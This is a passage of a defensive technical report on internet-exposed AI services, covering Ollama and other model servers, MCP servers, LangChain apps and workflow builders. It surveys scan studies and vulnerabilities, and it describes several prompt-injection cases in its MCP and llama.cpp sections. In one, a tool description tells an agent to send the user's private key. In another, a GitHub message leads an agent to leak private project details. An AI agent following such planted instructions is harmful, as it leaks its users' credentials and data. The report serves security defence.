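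By December 2015, at least 35,000 MongoDB databases were exposed to the internet, according to Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*. The most common version was 3.0.7, which listened only on the local machine by default. Many owners had evidently changed that setting, much as Ollama users do now.

The January 2017 ransom attacks on MongoDB relied on these open servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reported on 10 January that the attackers found the servers through Shodan, connected without a password, then listed the databases and deleted them. The same month, attackers did this to thousands of Elasticsearch databases. Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, said in *Protecting Against Attacks that Hold Your Data for Ransom* that the attacks involved no malware and no flaw in the product. A user in the forum thread *Ransom attack on Elasticsearch cluster?* asked how the attackers did it and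 was told that anyone could read, change or delete the data through the normal interface. Management functions already shared a port with everyday use, and attackers needed only valid requests to do the damage.

*Memory As A Service* (Matherly, 2015) counted more than 130,000 public servers running Memcached, a program that websites use to store temporary data. Anyone who connected to one could see its software version, how many connections it had and how much data it held.

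Jupyter's notebook server is the precedent for services that run code by design. Jupyter's *Security release* (2016) announced version 4.3 of the server, which required a secret token by default. Jupyter explained that anyone with access to the server could run arbitrary code.

The history also suggests that publicity and safer defaults won't end the exposure of AI services quickly. Sophos cites researchers who found in 2020, three years after the first wave of attacks, that attackers had wiped about half of the exposed MongoDB servers.

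The motive for attacking has changed more. The database attackers made money by taking data away, so their victims found out. An open model server is more useful to a thief if it keeps working, and deleting a model gives little leverage when the owner can download it again. Elzer and colleagues recorded only six deletion requests in 84 days. Anyone who could reach an open Jupyter server could already steal computing power by running their own programs on it. But a thief can use a model server without supplying a program, and the owner may notice nothing except slow replies.

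An open Flowise or MCP server can use its stored keys for anyone who sends it a request. An open database might also contain credentials, such as passwords, but a thief has to find them and use them somewhere else.

Triggering actions with plain language has no close counterpart in the earlier cases. MongoDB and Elasticsearch carried out fixed commands, and an owner could shut strangers out with a password or a private address. Those remedies still work for Pellow's Ollama, gateway and workflow editor, but not for the chat box, which has to accept text from the public. For the chat box, the developer has to limit what the tools can do, for example by letting the agent look up a single shipment by its number but not write its own database queries.

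## Model servers such as Ollama, vLLM and llama.cpp

A model server runs and manages models, and Ollama lets every caller do both. A stranger who reaches Pellow Freight's Ollama server can do almost anything its developer can, except change the settings Ollama reads at startup.

### What Ollama's API lets a caller do

Ollama's API reference, *API*, lists the functions in the table below and a few that report the server's state. None of them needs a password. The field for security requirements is empty in *List models*, Ollama's formal specification of the list function.

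| Function | What the owner uses it for | What a stranger can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| List | Seeing which models are on the machine | Learn what the machine can run, and perhaps the name of a private project |
| Run | Getting text or embeddings from a model | Use the owner's computing for free |
| Download ("pull") | Fetching a model from a library | Install a model of their choice, or fill the disk |
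| Upload ("push") | Publishing a model | Take a copy of a private model |
| Create | Making a model from an existing one or from uploaded files | Add a model with their own instructions |
| Copy | Duplicating a model under a new name | Give one model the name of another |
| Delete | Freeing disk space | Stop every application that uses the model |

A stranger who runs a model on an exposed server can do harm beyond the cost of the computing. According to Ollama's documentation, the server by default handles one request per model at a time and queues up to 512 more. If a stranger filled the queue with ten-second requests, Pellow's next customer would get an error message, and the backlog would take about 85 minutes to clear. A caller can also override the owner's setting and have Ollama keep a model in memory indefinitely instead of unloading it after the usual five minutes.

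Ollama's API has no function for reading other people's chats. Ollama doesn't store conversations for callers to retrieve, so a chat program resends the earlier messages with each new question.

A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights takes up 4.9 gigabytes, according to an example in llama.cpp's server guide, so downloading 20 models of that size would nearly fill a 100-gigabyte disk.

Uploading models from a server matters most if the owner has trained or adapted a model privately. In 2024, Wiz found more than 1,000 exposed Ollama servers, including some with private models not in Ollama's public library. It warned that anyone who could connect to such a server could steal or modify its models. Publishing to Ollama's own library requires an account, but Cyera found that the upload function would also send a model to an outside server chosen by the caller.

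A stranger may be able to use the owner's Ollama account too. Once the owner signs in, a key pair on the machine lets the local server publish models, download private ones and run larger models in Ollama's cloud. The local API doesn't authenticate callers, so a stranger's request for a cloud model would probably run on the owner's account. Owners who don't need the cloud models can disable them by setting `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1`.

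A stranger could also delete the model behind Pellow's chat box and create another with the same name but different instructions. Flowise requests the model by name, so it would send customers' questions to the replacement, and the developer might notice only that the answers had changed.

### How vLLM and llama.cpp compare

With vLLM and llama.cpp, the owner normally chooses one model when starting the server, so callers have less control over what the machine runs.

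| | Ollama | vLLM | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the model | Any caller | Normally the owner | Normally the owner |
| API key for the local server | None | Optional | Optional |
| Open even with a key | Everything, as there is no key | Several ways to run the model, and some controls | At least the health check |
| Runs tools itself | No | Only if the owner enables it | Only if the owner enables it |

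vLLM's key is easy to overestimate. Red Hat's *Configuring API key authentication* tells owners that vLLM refuses a request without the key, though it calls the key basic protection. But besides running the model by another route and pausing the server, a caller without the key can cancel other people's requests and reach a function for updating the model's weights, according to vLLM's security page.

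A vLLM server can also let strangers reach the network behind it. Some models accept images, and a caller can give the server a web address to fetch the image from. A stranger could instead give the address of an internal system that only the server can reach, such as the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. The vLLM project advises owners to restrict these downloads to named sites. It also recommends a reverse proxy that forwards only requests on an approved list, which would close the gaps in the key's coverage.

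By default, vLLM allows up to 16,384 separate answers per request. The vLLM project suggests a limit of 64 or 128 for public servers.

On a llama.cpp server without a key, a stranger can see whether the server is busy and where the model file is stored. The file's path may reveal a user or project name. llama.cpp's Docker example, like Ollama's, opens the server to every address.

### What SentinelLABS and Censys found

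*Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 study by SentinelLABS and Censys, describes what people run on exposed Ollama servers and how long those servers stay reachable. In 293 days of scanning, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 unique hosts in 130 countries.

Far fewer hosts were reachable at any one time. The observations average about 24,700 a day, so the researchers saw at most about that many different hosts on an average day. Most of the observations came from a small part of the total:

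| Times observed | Share of hosts | Approximate number | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | 63,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | 89,000 | About 23% |
| More than 100 | 13% | 23,000 | Nearly 76% |

The 23,000 hosts in the last row are the persistent core, and they are the most useful to a thief. A host that appeared once may have been a short experiment or a server whose owner soon closed the port. It may also have been a home machine whose address later changed, so the total could count the same machine several times. Other counts of Ollama servers range from LeakIX's 12,269 to Cyera's roughly 300,000.

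The split between homes and data centres depends on how the researchers classified the networks. By type of operator, 56% of hosts were on telecom networks. By type of infrastructure, 32% were on telecom or residential networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies. SentinelLABS considers both results accurate. Telecom companies also rent out servers, which may explain part of the difference, so the 56% is not a count of machines in people's homes.

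The locations also suggest that a large share of the hosts are in data centres. Virginia, which has many data centres, had 18% of the US hosts, and Beijing had 30% of the Chinese ones. Servers at smaller hosting companies tended to stay online and to have a model running. The researchers could not classify the network for 16% or 19% of the hosts, depending on the method. SentinelLABS points out that reporting abuse or getting a server shut down is hard when nobody knows who is responsible for it.

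Most hosts ran versions of the same few models. Llama was the most common, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or the days on which they saw each host. Llama and Qwen2 appeared together on 40,694 hosts. The 4-bit format Q4_K_M was on 48% of hosts, and the most common model size was 8 to 14 billion weights. Only 1.46% of hosts had 20 or more models. The scans appear to have run from about March to December 2025, so newer models have probably replaced some of these.

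SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how a popular model format handles text could affect a large share of these hosts at once, though the study doesn't identify such a flaw. The shared software is a more immediate problem, because every host in the study ran Ollama, and both Probllama and Bleeding Llama were flaws in Ollama's code.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, used a standard system prompt that told the model to ignore its safeguards. A system prompt is a set of instructions sent to the model along with the user's message. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could count only prompts that the API revealed. These prompts suggest what some owners wanted from their models, but they make little difference to what a stranger can do, because the stranger can send a different system prompt or download a model without safeguards.

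### What the "tools" label means

More than 48% of the hosts advertised support for tool calling. SentinelLABS took this to mean that the hosts could run code and use outside systems, but Ollama's documentation doesn't support that interpretation. SentinelLABS rated tool use on open servers as the most severe risk it found.

Ollama's *Tool calling* shows how the process works:

1. The calling program sends a prompt, along with descriptions of the tools it can offer.
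2. If the model chooses a tool, Ollama returns the tool's name and the inputs for it.
3. The calling program runs the tool.
4. The calling program sends the result to Ollama in a new request, and the model uses it to write an answer.

Ollama's *Tool support*, which announced the feature, uses "tools" as a category of models. *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for the Spring AI programming framework, describes the same division of work.

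If a stranger sends Pellow's Ollama a prompt describing a tool that deletes every file on the machine, the model might well generate a call to it. Ollama would then send the stranger a short piece of text with the tool's name. No files would be deleted, because the tool exists only in the stranger's description.

The 48% is therefore the share of hosts that had a model that supports tool calling. A host counts even if its owner has connected no tools. The study's figures for models that can read images (22%) and for "thinking" models (26%) also describe the models and don't show how owners use them.

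SentinelLABS makes a similar mistake when it warns that strangers could get private documents by asking Ollama for their contents. Ollama doesn't fetch documents. The warning was based on hosts with both a chat model and an embedding model, which suggests that their owners had built document search. At Pellow, Flowise fetches the documents, so a stranger who asks Ollama directly to summarise the customs files will get a refusal or an invented answer. The study is also wrong to suggest that attackers could use tool calling to send traffic through a household's internet connection, since the tool would run on the attacker's side.

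The label does matter to someone who wants to steal computing power for an AI agent, because an agent needs a model that can output tool calls. The person who tried to run the Strix hacking agent on Zenity Labs' decoy needed such a model. The agent's tools then run on the thief's machine and may be used to attack a third party, while the server's owner provides the computing power.

An open Ollama server can also endanger the owner's tools. If a stranger replaces the model that Pellow's chat box uses, Flowise receives the new model's replies and runs the tools they request, using its own access to the shipment database. The harm depends on what Flowise allows, so a scan of Ollama's port can't measure it.

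Other model servers can run tools themselves. The August 2026 manual for Debian's *llama-server*, the llama.cpp server, lists optional tools that read and write files and run shell commands. These tools are off by default and run directly on the host machine unless the owner chooses a container. The manual warns against enabling them in untrusted environments. vLLM has an optional tool that runs Python code written by the model in a Docker container, but the container may still be able to reach other machines on the owner's network. An exposed server with these tools enabled would be much closer to what SentinelLABS describes, but the SentinelLABS study covered only Ollama.

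With llama.cpp's tools enabled, even a server that strangers can't reach is at some risk, because an attack can come through the user's own browser. Corona (2026) reported in *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)* that a malicious link could open the program's chat page and automatically send the attacker's message. By default, the page asks the user to approve each tool call, which gives the victim a chance to stop the attack, but users can turn this off.

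### Probllama

Probllama (CVE-2024-37032), a vulnerability Wiz found in Ollama in May 2024, let a stranger overwrite files on a server through a routine download. In Docker installations, the stranger could also run commands and take over the server. Up-to-date servers are no longer affected.

When Ollama downloads a model, it first receives a list of the model's files. The list identifies each file by its digest, a string of 64 characters calculated from the file's contents, and Ollama uses the digest in the saved file's name. Wiz's *CVE-2024-37032* explains that Ollama didn't check the digest's format. A malicious list could contain a path to another folder in place of a digest, and Ollama would write the file there.

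The attacker also needed Ollama to download from a source the attacker controlled. This was easy on an open server, because any caller can request a download and name the library to use. Wiz then found that the same missing check let it use the upload function to make Ollama send out the contents of other files. This put at risk private models, saved passwords and anything else the program could read.

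Docker installations were the worst affected because Ollama ran there as root, the account with full control of the system. Wiz changed a system file so that Ollama loaded Wiz's code the next time it started a new process. A container normally confines an intruder to some extent, but this one held the models and had network access.

Ollama released the fix in version 0.1.34 on 8 May 2024, three days after Wiz reported the flaw. On 10 June, a month after the release, Wiz still found many exposed servers running vulnerable versions. It published its account on 24 June.

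### Bleeding Llama

The Bleeding Llama vulnerability (CVE-2026-7482) lets a stranger copy parts of an Ollama server's memory. Its severity score is 9.1 out of 10. It affects versions before 0.17.1, according to the CVE record quoted in The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026).

The flaw is in the code that converts a model's weights from one number format to another. A model file in the common GGUF format includes a count of the numbers in each block of weights. Ollama didn't check that count against the amount of data in the file. If the count was a million but the file held only a thousand numbers, Ollama read the thousand and then kept reading whatever came next in its memory. It saved everything it had read as part of the new model.

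Ollama is written in Go, which normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of its data. Cyera traced the flaw to the one place where Ollama's developers had used a Go feature that bypasses this protection.

A stranger could collect the stolen data by telling Ollama to upload the new model to their own server. The attack took three requests, all to functions that Ollama lets any caller use. In Cyera's demonstration, three people were chatting with a model on the same server, and the retrieved file contained users' prompts, system prompts and environment variables. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords and API keys.

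A single attack can copy only what is in memory at the time, which is probably less than the conversation history of all users that Cyera warns could be lost. But chat programs resend earlier messages with each question, so one recent request can contain a long conversation, and an attacker can repeat the attack. Programmers who connect coding agents to Ollama may lose even more, because the agents send it file contents and command output.

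At Pellow, the memory of the Ollama server on machine A could contain customers' questions and the passages from customs files that Flowise added to them. A stranger who couldn't get those passages by asking the model could have taken them this way. The keys to Pellow's OpenAI and Anthropic accounts would be safer, because LiteLLM holds them on machine B.

Cyera told Ollama about the flaw on 2 February 2026, but the flaw did not appear in the CVE catalogue until 1 May. Ollama replied on 25 February with a proposed fix and asked the researcher to request a CVE number independently. The researcher warned the next day that users wouldn't know the update was urgent if Ollama released it without calling it a security fix. MITRE, which runs the catalogue, had not resolved the request by late April, so Cyera turned to a company that can also assign CVE numbers. Until the flaw was listed, scanners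 that relied on the catalogue had no entry to match against vulnerable servers.

Many public servers also need manual updates. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads new versions automatically and only needs a restart. On Linux, which most rented servers use, the owner has to run the installer again. Cyera also advises anyone whose server was public to replace the keys and passwords it held, in case someone copied them before the update.

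Both Probllama and Bleeding Llama depended on functions for managing models, which Pellow's chat box never uses. Flowise and Open WebUI mostly need Ollama to run models, and the developer can manage the models while logged in to machine A. A proxy that accepted only requests to run or list models would have blocked both attacks before Ollama released a fix. It would also stop a stranger from replacing or deleting the model, but it would have to require a login to stop strangers from stealing computing power.

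## MCP servers

An MCP server carries out actions for AI agents, often using a password or key that its owner has stored in it. If it doesn't check who is calling, strangers can use its tools with the owner's access.

At Pellow Freight, Flowise uses an MCP server to look up records in the shipment database. The server's `find_shipment` tool takes a shipment number and returns its status, and its `query_database` tool runs any query written in SQL, the usual language for databases. So far, only programs on machine B can reach the server. Suppose the developer wants to use these tools from a coding assistant at home, so they open the server's port to every address.

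### From connection to tool call

An AI application exchanges messages with an MCP server through a component called a client. The Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025) describes how a session begins, and every version up to November 2025 used this procedure. At Pellow, a session looks like this:

| Step | The client sends | Pellow's server returns |
|---|---|---|
| Open the session | `initialize`, with a protocol version, the client's name and the optional features it supports | A protocol version, the server's name and the features it offers |
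| Confirm | A notice that the client is ready | No reply |
| List the tools | `tools/list` | Both tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes |
| Call a tool | `tools/call`, with the name `find_shipment` and a shipment number | The shipment's status |

The first two steps, known as the handshake, let the two programs agree on a version and avoid features that either lacks. The client supplies its own name and nothing in the handshake proves it, so these steps aren't a security check. A server may also offer resources, such as files a client can read, and prompts, which are reusable templates. Clients can list both in the same way.

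The version of 28 July 2026 removes the handshake. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, the protocol's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), explain that each request now carries its own version and client details. An owner can therefore run many copies of a server and let any of them answer. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes (2026), every server must support a new request, `server/discover`, which returns the server's versions, features and name. Clients may skip this request, so a stranger who already knows a tool's name can call that tool in a single request.

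### Why one client can question every server

Every MCP server that offers tools responds to `tools/list` in the same format. Each tool's entry lists the inputs it needs and their types in machine-readable form, so a client can build a valid call to a tool its programmer had never heard of. AI applications depend on this because the model reads the descriptions and fills in the inputs. Attackers can use the same software to call unfamiliar tools.

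Knostic, an AI security company, used the common format to confirm which machines were running MCP servers. Its program sent `initialize` to each candidate, checked that the reply had the right structure and matched the request, and then requested the list of tools. If the server's main address didn't work, the program tried common paths (the part of a web address after the host name). The program would have missed a server at an unusual path, but anyone who learned the path could still use the server if it didn't require a password.

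A client can handle both old and new servers because the Model Context Protocol's compatibility rules have it fall back to the old handshake when a server returns a "method not found" error. A scanner that sends only the old handshake will miss servers that support only the new version, so older scanning tools need an update.

The July 2026 version also makes servers easier to protect with a proxy. HTTP requests must now name the method and any tool they call in their headers, so a proxy can allow `tools/list` but block `tools/call`, or block a single tool.

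### How an open server becomes a privileged proxy

Pellow's shipment database accepts connections only from the private network, so a stranger on the internet can't connect to it directly. But when the stranger calls `query_database`, the MCP server signs in to the database with its own stored password, runs the query and returns the rows. Wiz calls such a server a privileged proxy. The stranger never sees the password, and changing it wouldn't block these queries, because Pellow would have to give the new one to the MCP server.

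The stranger can do whatever the stored password permits. If Pellow created a database account that can only read shipment records, the stranger can read those records. If the developer used the administrator's password to get the demo working, the stranger may be able to change or delete them too.

Wiz found servers of this kind, some run by Fortune 500 companies. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance. Another gave access to an internal issue tracker, where staff had recorded security problems and passwords. A third belonged to a business-reporting system and let any caller list and query all the connected databases.

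Other servers offered tools to create, change or delete records. Wiz didn't call these tools, to avoid causing damage, so it couldn't confirm that they worked. One tool was for sending a text message or email to a group of people. The security-ratings company Bitsight found similar tools for sending WhatsApp messages in bulk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (2025). Bitsight also found servers that could run commands inside live containers on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines.

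Some MCP servers let a stranger obtain credentials and use them elsewhere. If a tool fetches any web address a caller supplies, the caller can use it to reach the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials, as with vLLM's image downloads. Wiz obtained temporary credentials on a small number of servers this way. Other tools returned secrets directly, including one that retrieved program logs containing API keys.

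Since March 2025, developers have been able to label a tool as read-only or destructive. The labels can help an AI application decide when to ask its user for approval. They don't restrict the tool, so a stranger's client can ignore them.

### What the specification requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web should use a scheme based on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. Local servers that run as helper processes should instead take their credentials from their machine's settings.

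If Pellow's developer adopted the OAuth scheme, the coding assistant would connect in four steps:

1. The assistant sends a request. The MCP server refuses it and tells the assistant where to find the login service.
2. The assistant opens a browser page, where the developer signs in and approves the connection.
3. The login service issues an access token, a string that works for a limited set of actions on this server.
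4. The assistant includes the token in every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this server.

A stranger would be refused at the first step. The current version also lets a server show each caller only the tools their token covers, according to the Model Context Protocol's rules on tools. Pellow could give the coding assistant access to both tools but limit Flowise to `find_shipment`.

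The rules have changed with each version, but none has made authorization compulsory:

| Version | What it did about authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Defined no method |
| March 2025 | Added the optional OAuth 2.1 scheme |
| June 2025 | Had servers direct clients to the right login service, and required clients to name the server each token is for |
| November 2025 | Recommended a standard way for clients to identify themselves to a login service they haven't used before |
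| July 2026 | Tightened checks on which login service has replied, and barred clients from reusing one service's credentials with another |

Most of the changes since March 2025 protect people who already use authorization, and they don't help if the developer never added a login. For example, the June 2025 rule on naming the server prevents malicious servers from obtaining tokens, according to that version's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

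Authorization is optional for good reasons. A local server that nobody can reach over a network doesn't need a login, and neither does a public weather service. But this leaves developers to decide whether to protect private remote servers, and OAuth takes work. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers spend more of their integration time on authorization than on anything else. A developer who is the only outside user could use an ordinary API key instead, which the Model Context Protocol's overview also allows. A private network connection to machine B would be simpler still.

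### What Censys found in April 2026

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* is the largest published scan of MCP servers. The company began collecting data on 24 April 2026, about 17 months after Anthropic introduced the protocol. By 28 April it had identified 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses in 56 countries. Amazon's networks hosted 22% of them. The scanner completed the handshake and read the lists of tools, resources and prompts, but never called a tool.

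There are fewer owners than services. One address had 177 services and another had 141, probably because each was a proxy for many servers behind it. Another 319 services were regional copies of what looked like a local-government assistant, all with the same tools. The scan also found 4,823 services that answered only when the scanner gave the right host name, so a scan that tried only IP addresses would have missed them.

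Censys sorted the services by matching the names of their tools against lists of patterns. These were the main categories:

| Category | Services | What the tools do |
|---|---|---|
| Data and knowledge | 1,776 | Query databases, store agents' memories, convert documents |
| Infrastructure | 1,549 | Control machines, read logs, manage cloud accounts |
| Content and media | 523 | Search news, edit designs, generate images |
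| Business operations | 504 | Manage customer records, recruitment, invoices and advertising |
| Finance | 485 | Mostly retrieve share prices and other market data |
| Commerce | 448 | Search products, fill shopping carts, book travel |
| Communication | 246 | Read and send email and messages |
| AI and agents | 128 | Coordinate other agents |
| Security | 41 | Look up software flaws or test systems for them |

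A service could appear in more than one category, and more than half fitted none. The data category included 1,056 services with direct database access, many of which advertised a tool like Pellow's `query_database`.

The infrastructure category included 687 services for system control, about 5% of the total. They offered tools for running commands, managing programs or operating a desktop. One server, apparently on somebody's laptop, listed tools for using the command line and reading the clipboard. Another, for Windows machines, offered tools for taking screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard.

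About 90 services had a tool with an explicit name such as `run_command` or `execute_command`. This is a better guide to how many services deliberately offer command execution than the figure of 687, which also covers other kinds of control. But the count is based only on tool names, so it would miss a tool that ran commands under a vaguer name.

By 6 May, Censys had found more than 21,000 MCP servers, up from 12,520 about a week earlier. That rise is too fast to treat as growth in the number of servers. The scanner was new and still finding machines that had probably been online for some time.

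### Earlier counts and the puzzle of versions

The earlier studies found far fewer servers. In *Exposing the Unseen*, Goldberg reports that Knostic used Shodan to identify 1,862. Researchers manually checked 119 of these, and all 119 listed their tools without a login. Goldberg concludes that none of the servers was secure.

Knostic's result doesn't measure what share of all MCP servers have a login. Knostic looked for servers that answered a handshake without credentials, so its sample was unlikely to include servers that required a token from the start. The result does show that servers that complete an anonymous handshake usually list their tools as well.

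SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that Bitsight's researchers had found roughly 1,000 servers without authorization by sending handshakes to the usual paths. In Bitsight's own account, *It's 2 AM*, Cruz blames the specification's "optional authorization". GuidePoint Security's *When MCP Deployment Security Makes You Say AI, AI, AI* reports over 2,000 open servers. These studies used different search methods, so the higher Censys figure doesn't show that exposure grew tenfold in a few months.

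Censys and Wiz also disagree about which version of the protocol most servers run. Censys recorded the March 2025 version on 89.4% of services, while Wiz found that nearly all the servers it examined used the original version of November 2024. Censys said that the protocol had two versions and that the March 2025 one was the latest stable release, but the June and November 2025 versions had come out before its scan. The July 2026 version is the fifth release, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), and the Model Context Protocol's site lists it as current.

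The old handshake may explain the difference. *Lifecycle* requires a server to reply with the version a client requests if it supports that version, even if it also supports a newer one. If the Censys scanner requested the March 2025 version and the Wiz scanner requested the original, most servers would reply to each company with the version it reported. Censys couldn't explain why 219 services replied with the June or November 2025 version. Those services may no longer have supported the version Censys requested.

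The version figures are therefore poor evidence of how old the servers are. This weakens Wiz's argument that most servers lack a login because they were built before the protocol had one. Many may support a newer version whose optional login the developer never set up.

### How many open servers are dangerous

Some MCP servers are public on purpose. Censys found 388 services for news and media, and 69 servers named "weather". A company that publishes product information has a reason to let any agent search it. Wiz accepts that anonymous access is often intended, and judges the risk by what a server can do and which systems it connects to.

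A listed tool may also not work for an outside user. A server can publish its tool list openly and check credentials only when someone calls a tool. Other servers are unfinished projects with no database behind them. Censys acknowledges both possibilities, although it also describes all the servers in its report as accessible without authentication. Its scan confirmed unauthenticated access to the tool lists, but not to the tools themselves.

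Wiz also called some of the read-only tools. About 70% of the exposed servers returned their full list of tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data when Wiz called a tool, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. If every server that returned data had also listed its tools, about 60% of the servers with open lists had at least one tool that returned data. A count of open lists therefore overstates how many servers a stranger can use.

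If the 10% figure held for the 12,520 services in the Censys scan, about 1,250 would have access to something sensitive. The true number could well be lower, because Wiz studied organisations' cloud environments, which probably hold more valuable data than the hobby projects in an internet-wide scan. Wiz also doesn't say how many servers it tested, so the margin of error is unknown.

Some MCP servers that appear to expose sensitive data may be decoys. Censys found one called "prod-corp-mcp-server" on 18 hosts. It offered production database settings and what looked like many API keys, but none of the data appeared to be genuine, and Censys concluded that the server was probably a honeypot or a test.

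These objections are weaker for the roughly 90 services with tools named for running commands. Few owners would want strangers to run commands on their machines, although security researchers might set up decoys that appear to allow it. Even if the tools worked on only a tenth of these services, about nine would let anyone on the internet run commands on the owner's machine without exploiting a software flaw.

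### Servers in public registries

Developers also publish MCP servers in online registries for others to use. OX Security, a software-security company, studied these listings in *Welcome to the Jungle*, an article it contributed to The Hacker News in October 2026. It collected 15,465 listings from five registries and found 5,095 unique host names after removing duplicates.

The owners of these servers advertise them, so a reachable server isn't evidence of a mistake. The study is mainly about the risk to people who connect their agents to someone else's server. An agent may send customer data to the server, and the server's replies, which can contain a prompt injection, go into the model's input.

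About 2.3% of the host names (117) no longer led to a server. Six of these were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. A new owner would receive requests from any agent still set up to use the old server, and could answer with their own tools.

Censys found an MCP server that was openly labelled as malicious and was probably a demonstration. One of its tools was presented as a way to add two numbers, but the tool's description included instructions for the agent to read the user's private login key and send it along with the numbers. A model reads tool descriptions as part of its input, so it might follow the instructions before the user notices anything odd.

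OX found that 0.45% of the host names, about 23, used consumer tunnelling services, mainly ngrok. These servers probably ran on personal machines, so they would be available only while those machines were switched on. OX also found that 15.6% of the host names led to machines outside the United States. This figure is harder to interpret because which servers count as foreign depends on where the user is. An American company may have rules about where its data can go, but for a European company, most of the other 84% would be foreign.

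The Hacker News article criticizes the registries for not reviewing what they list. It acknowledges that a review would have limits, because a remote server can run code that differs from what its developer has published. Users would still have to trust whoever operates the server.

### Flaws between the server and the database

Akamai, a cloud and security company, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers, focusing on how they connect to the systems behind them. It found flaws in three servers for querying databases.

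The MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for fast reports, had a login and checked each query before running it. But it added the database name to the query without checking it. An attacker could put extra commands in that field, a flaw known as SQL injection, and the security check missed them because it examined only the first part of the query. The attacker needed access to a client that was already connected, so the login limited who could exploit the flaw. Apache released a fix on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai reported the problem.

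The MCP server for Apache Pinot, another reporting database, was easier to attack. When its owner enabled web access, it listened on every network address and required no login. It checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data, so a stranger could read any table. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, which develops the server, added optional OAuth authentication in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai first contacted it. Akamai notes that the weak query check remained in the code.

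The third server, for Alibaba's RDS database service, let anyone who could reach it search descriptions of the database's tables. These descriptions could include table and column names, which would help an attacker plan further queries. Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw, so owners have to block access themselves.

Akamai reported three flawed servers out of 300, but these were only the cases it chose to describe in detail, so the total may be higher. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI to search more than 19,000 MCP server code repositories and estimated that between 3.1% and 8.6% had exploitable flaws. Many of those projects may never have run on a public machine. Other AI programs with MCP functions, including the LiteLLM gateway, have also had flaws.

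A login would have kept strangers away from the Pinot and Alibaba servers, but an approved agent can still make unsafe requests. Censys describes a May 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs posted a public message on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with instructions for AI agents hidden in it. When a user's agent read the message through GitHub's MCP server, it followed the instructions and revealed information about the user's private projects, all of which it had permission to see.

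Pellow's developer should therefore close the public port and connect from home through a VPN. The developer should also limit what the server can do by removing `query_database`, which Flowise doesn't need, and giving the server a database account that can read only the shipment records.

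## LangChain applications, workflow builders and model gateways

An MCP server usually holds credentials for one or two systems. The applications that call MCP servers and models often hold many more, and some run any code a user gives them. This is true of workflow builders such as Langflow and Flowise, and personal agents such as OpenClaw. LangChain is harder to classify because it isn't a service.

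### What an exposed LangChain app is

LangChain is a code library with no network port or login page of its own. An "exposed LangChain app" is a web server that somebody built with the library, and a stranger who reaches it can do whatever its code allows.

Suppose Pellow Freight's developer uses LangChain to write a short Python program that takes a question about import duty, searches the customs files and asks a model for an answer. To let colleagues use it, the developer has to put a web server in front of it. There are three usual ways to do this:

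| Way of serving the program | What it provides | What a stranger gets if there is no login |
|---|---|---|
| Custom program using FastAPI, a general toolkit for web APIs | The functions the developer writes, and an automatic page describing them | A list of the functions and their inputs, and the use of all of them |
| LangServe | Standard functions for running the application, and a test page | Answers drawn from the owner's documents, at the owner's expense |
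| LangGraph Server | Saved conversations, long-running jobs and scheduled jobs | Other people's conversations, and the ability to start or schedule jobs |

LangChain's developers now recommend LangGraph Server over LangServe for new projects. LangGraph Server saves each conversation as a "thread" so that an agent can resume it later, and callers can search the threads. A stranger who gets access can therefore read past conversations, which Ollama doesn't store. LangChain's hosted version requires an API key, but developers who host the server themselves have to add the access check.

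FastAPI's development command listens only on the local machine, while its production command listens on every address. A developer who moves a program from a laptop to a rented server in the normal way may therefore make it public without changing any code.

Scanners can recognise LangServe and LangGraph Server by their standard paths, but a custom LangChain program has no such fingerprint. Its replies may show that it uses FastAPI, but many programs unrelated to AI use FastAPI too. A count of exposed LangServe pages would miss these custom programs, so nobody can count LangChain apps the way scanners count Ollama servers. Attackers don't need a full count, and Wiz's LangChain decoys still attracted attempts to make an agent run commands.

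A flaw in LangChain can affect many of these servers at once. In December 2025, its developers fixed one (CVE-2025-68664) in the code that saves objects as text and loads them again. LangChain marks its own saved objects with a label, but it didn't check whether a user's data contained the same label. A program that saved and reloaded such data could treat it as a LangChain object and fill in a secret from the server's environment variables. Pellow's developer can check the installed version in a few seconds. An outside scan generally can't, because servers don't normally disclose which libraries they use.

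### Why an open workflow builder is dangerous

A workflow builder is a programming tool used through a web page. In Langflow, each box in a workflow is a piece of Python that the user can open and rewrite, and the server runs the result. Flowise users can add boxes that contain JavaScript. A stranger who gets into the editor can therefore run code without exploiting a flaw.

Both programs encrypt the credentials they save, and the open Flowise instance that Marr examined hid their values from visitors. But the server has to decrypt a credential to use it, so it needs access to the key. Code running on the server can usually get both the key and the encrypted credentials.

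A login is the main barrier to strangers using these programs, but owners can easily run them without one. Before version 3.0, Flowise required no account unless the owner had set a username and password. Langflow has an automatic login setting that signs in every visitor as the administrator, which is convenient on a laptop but dangerous on a public server.

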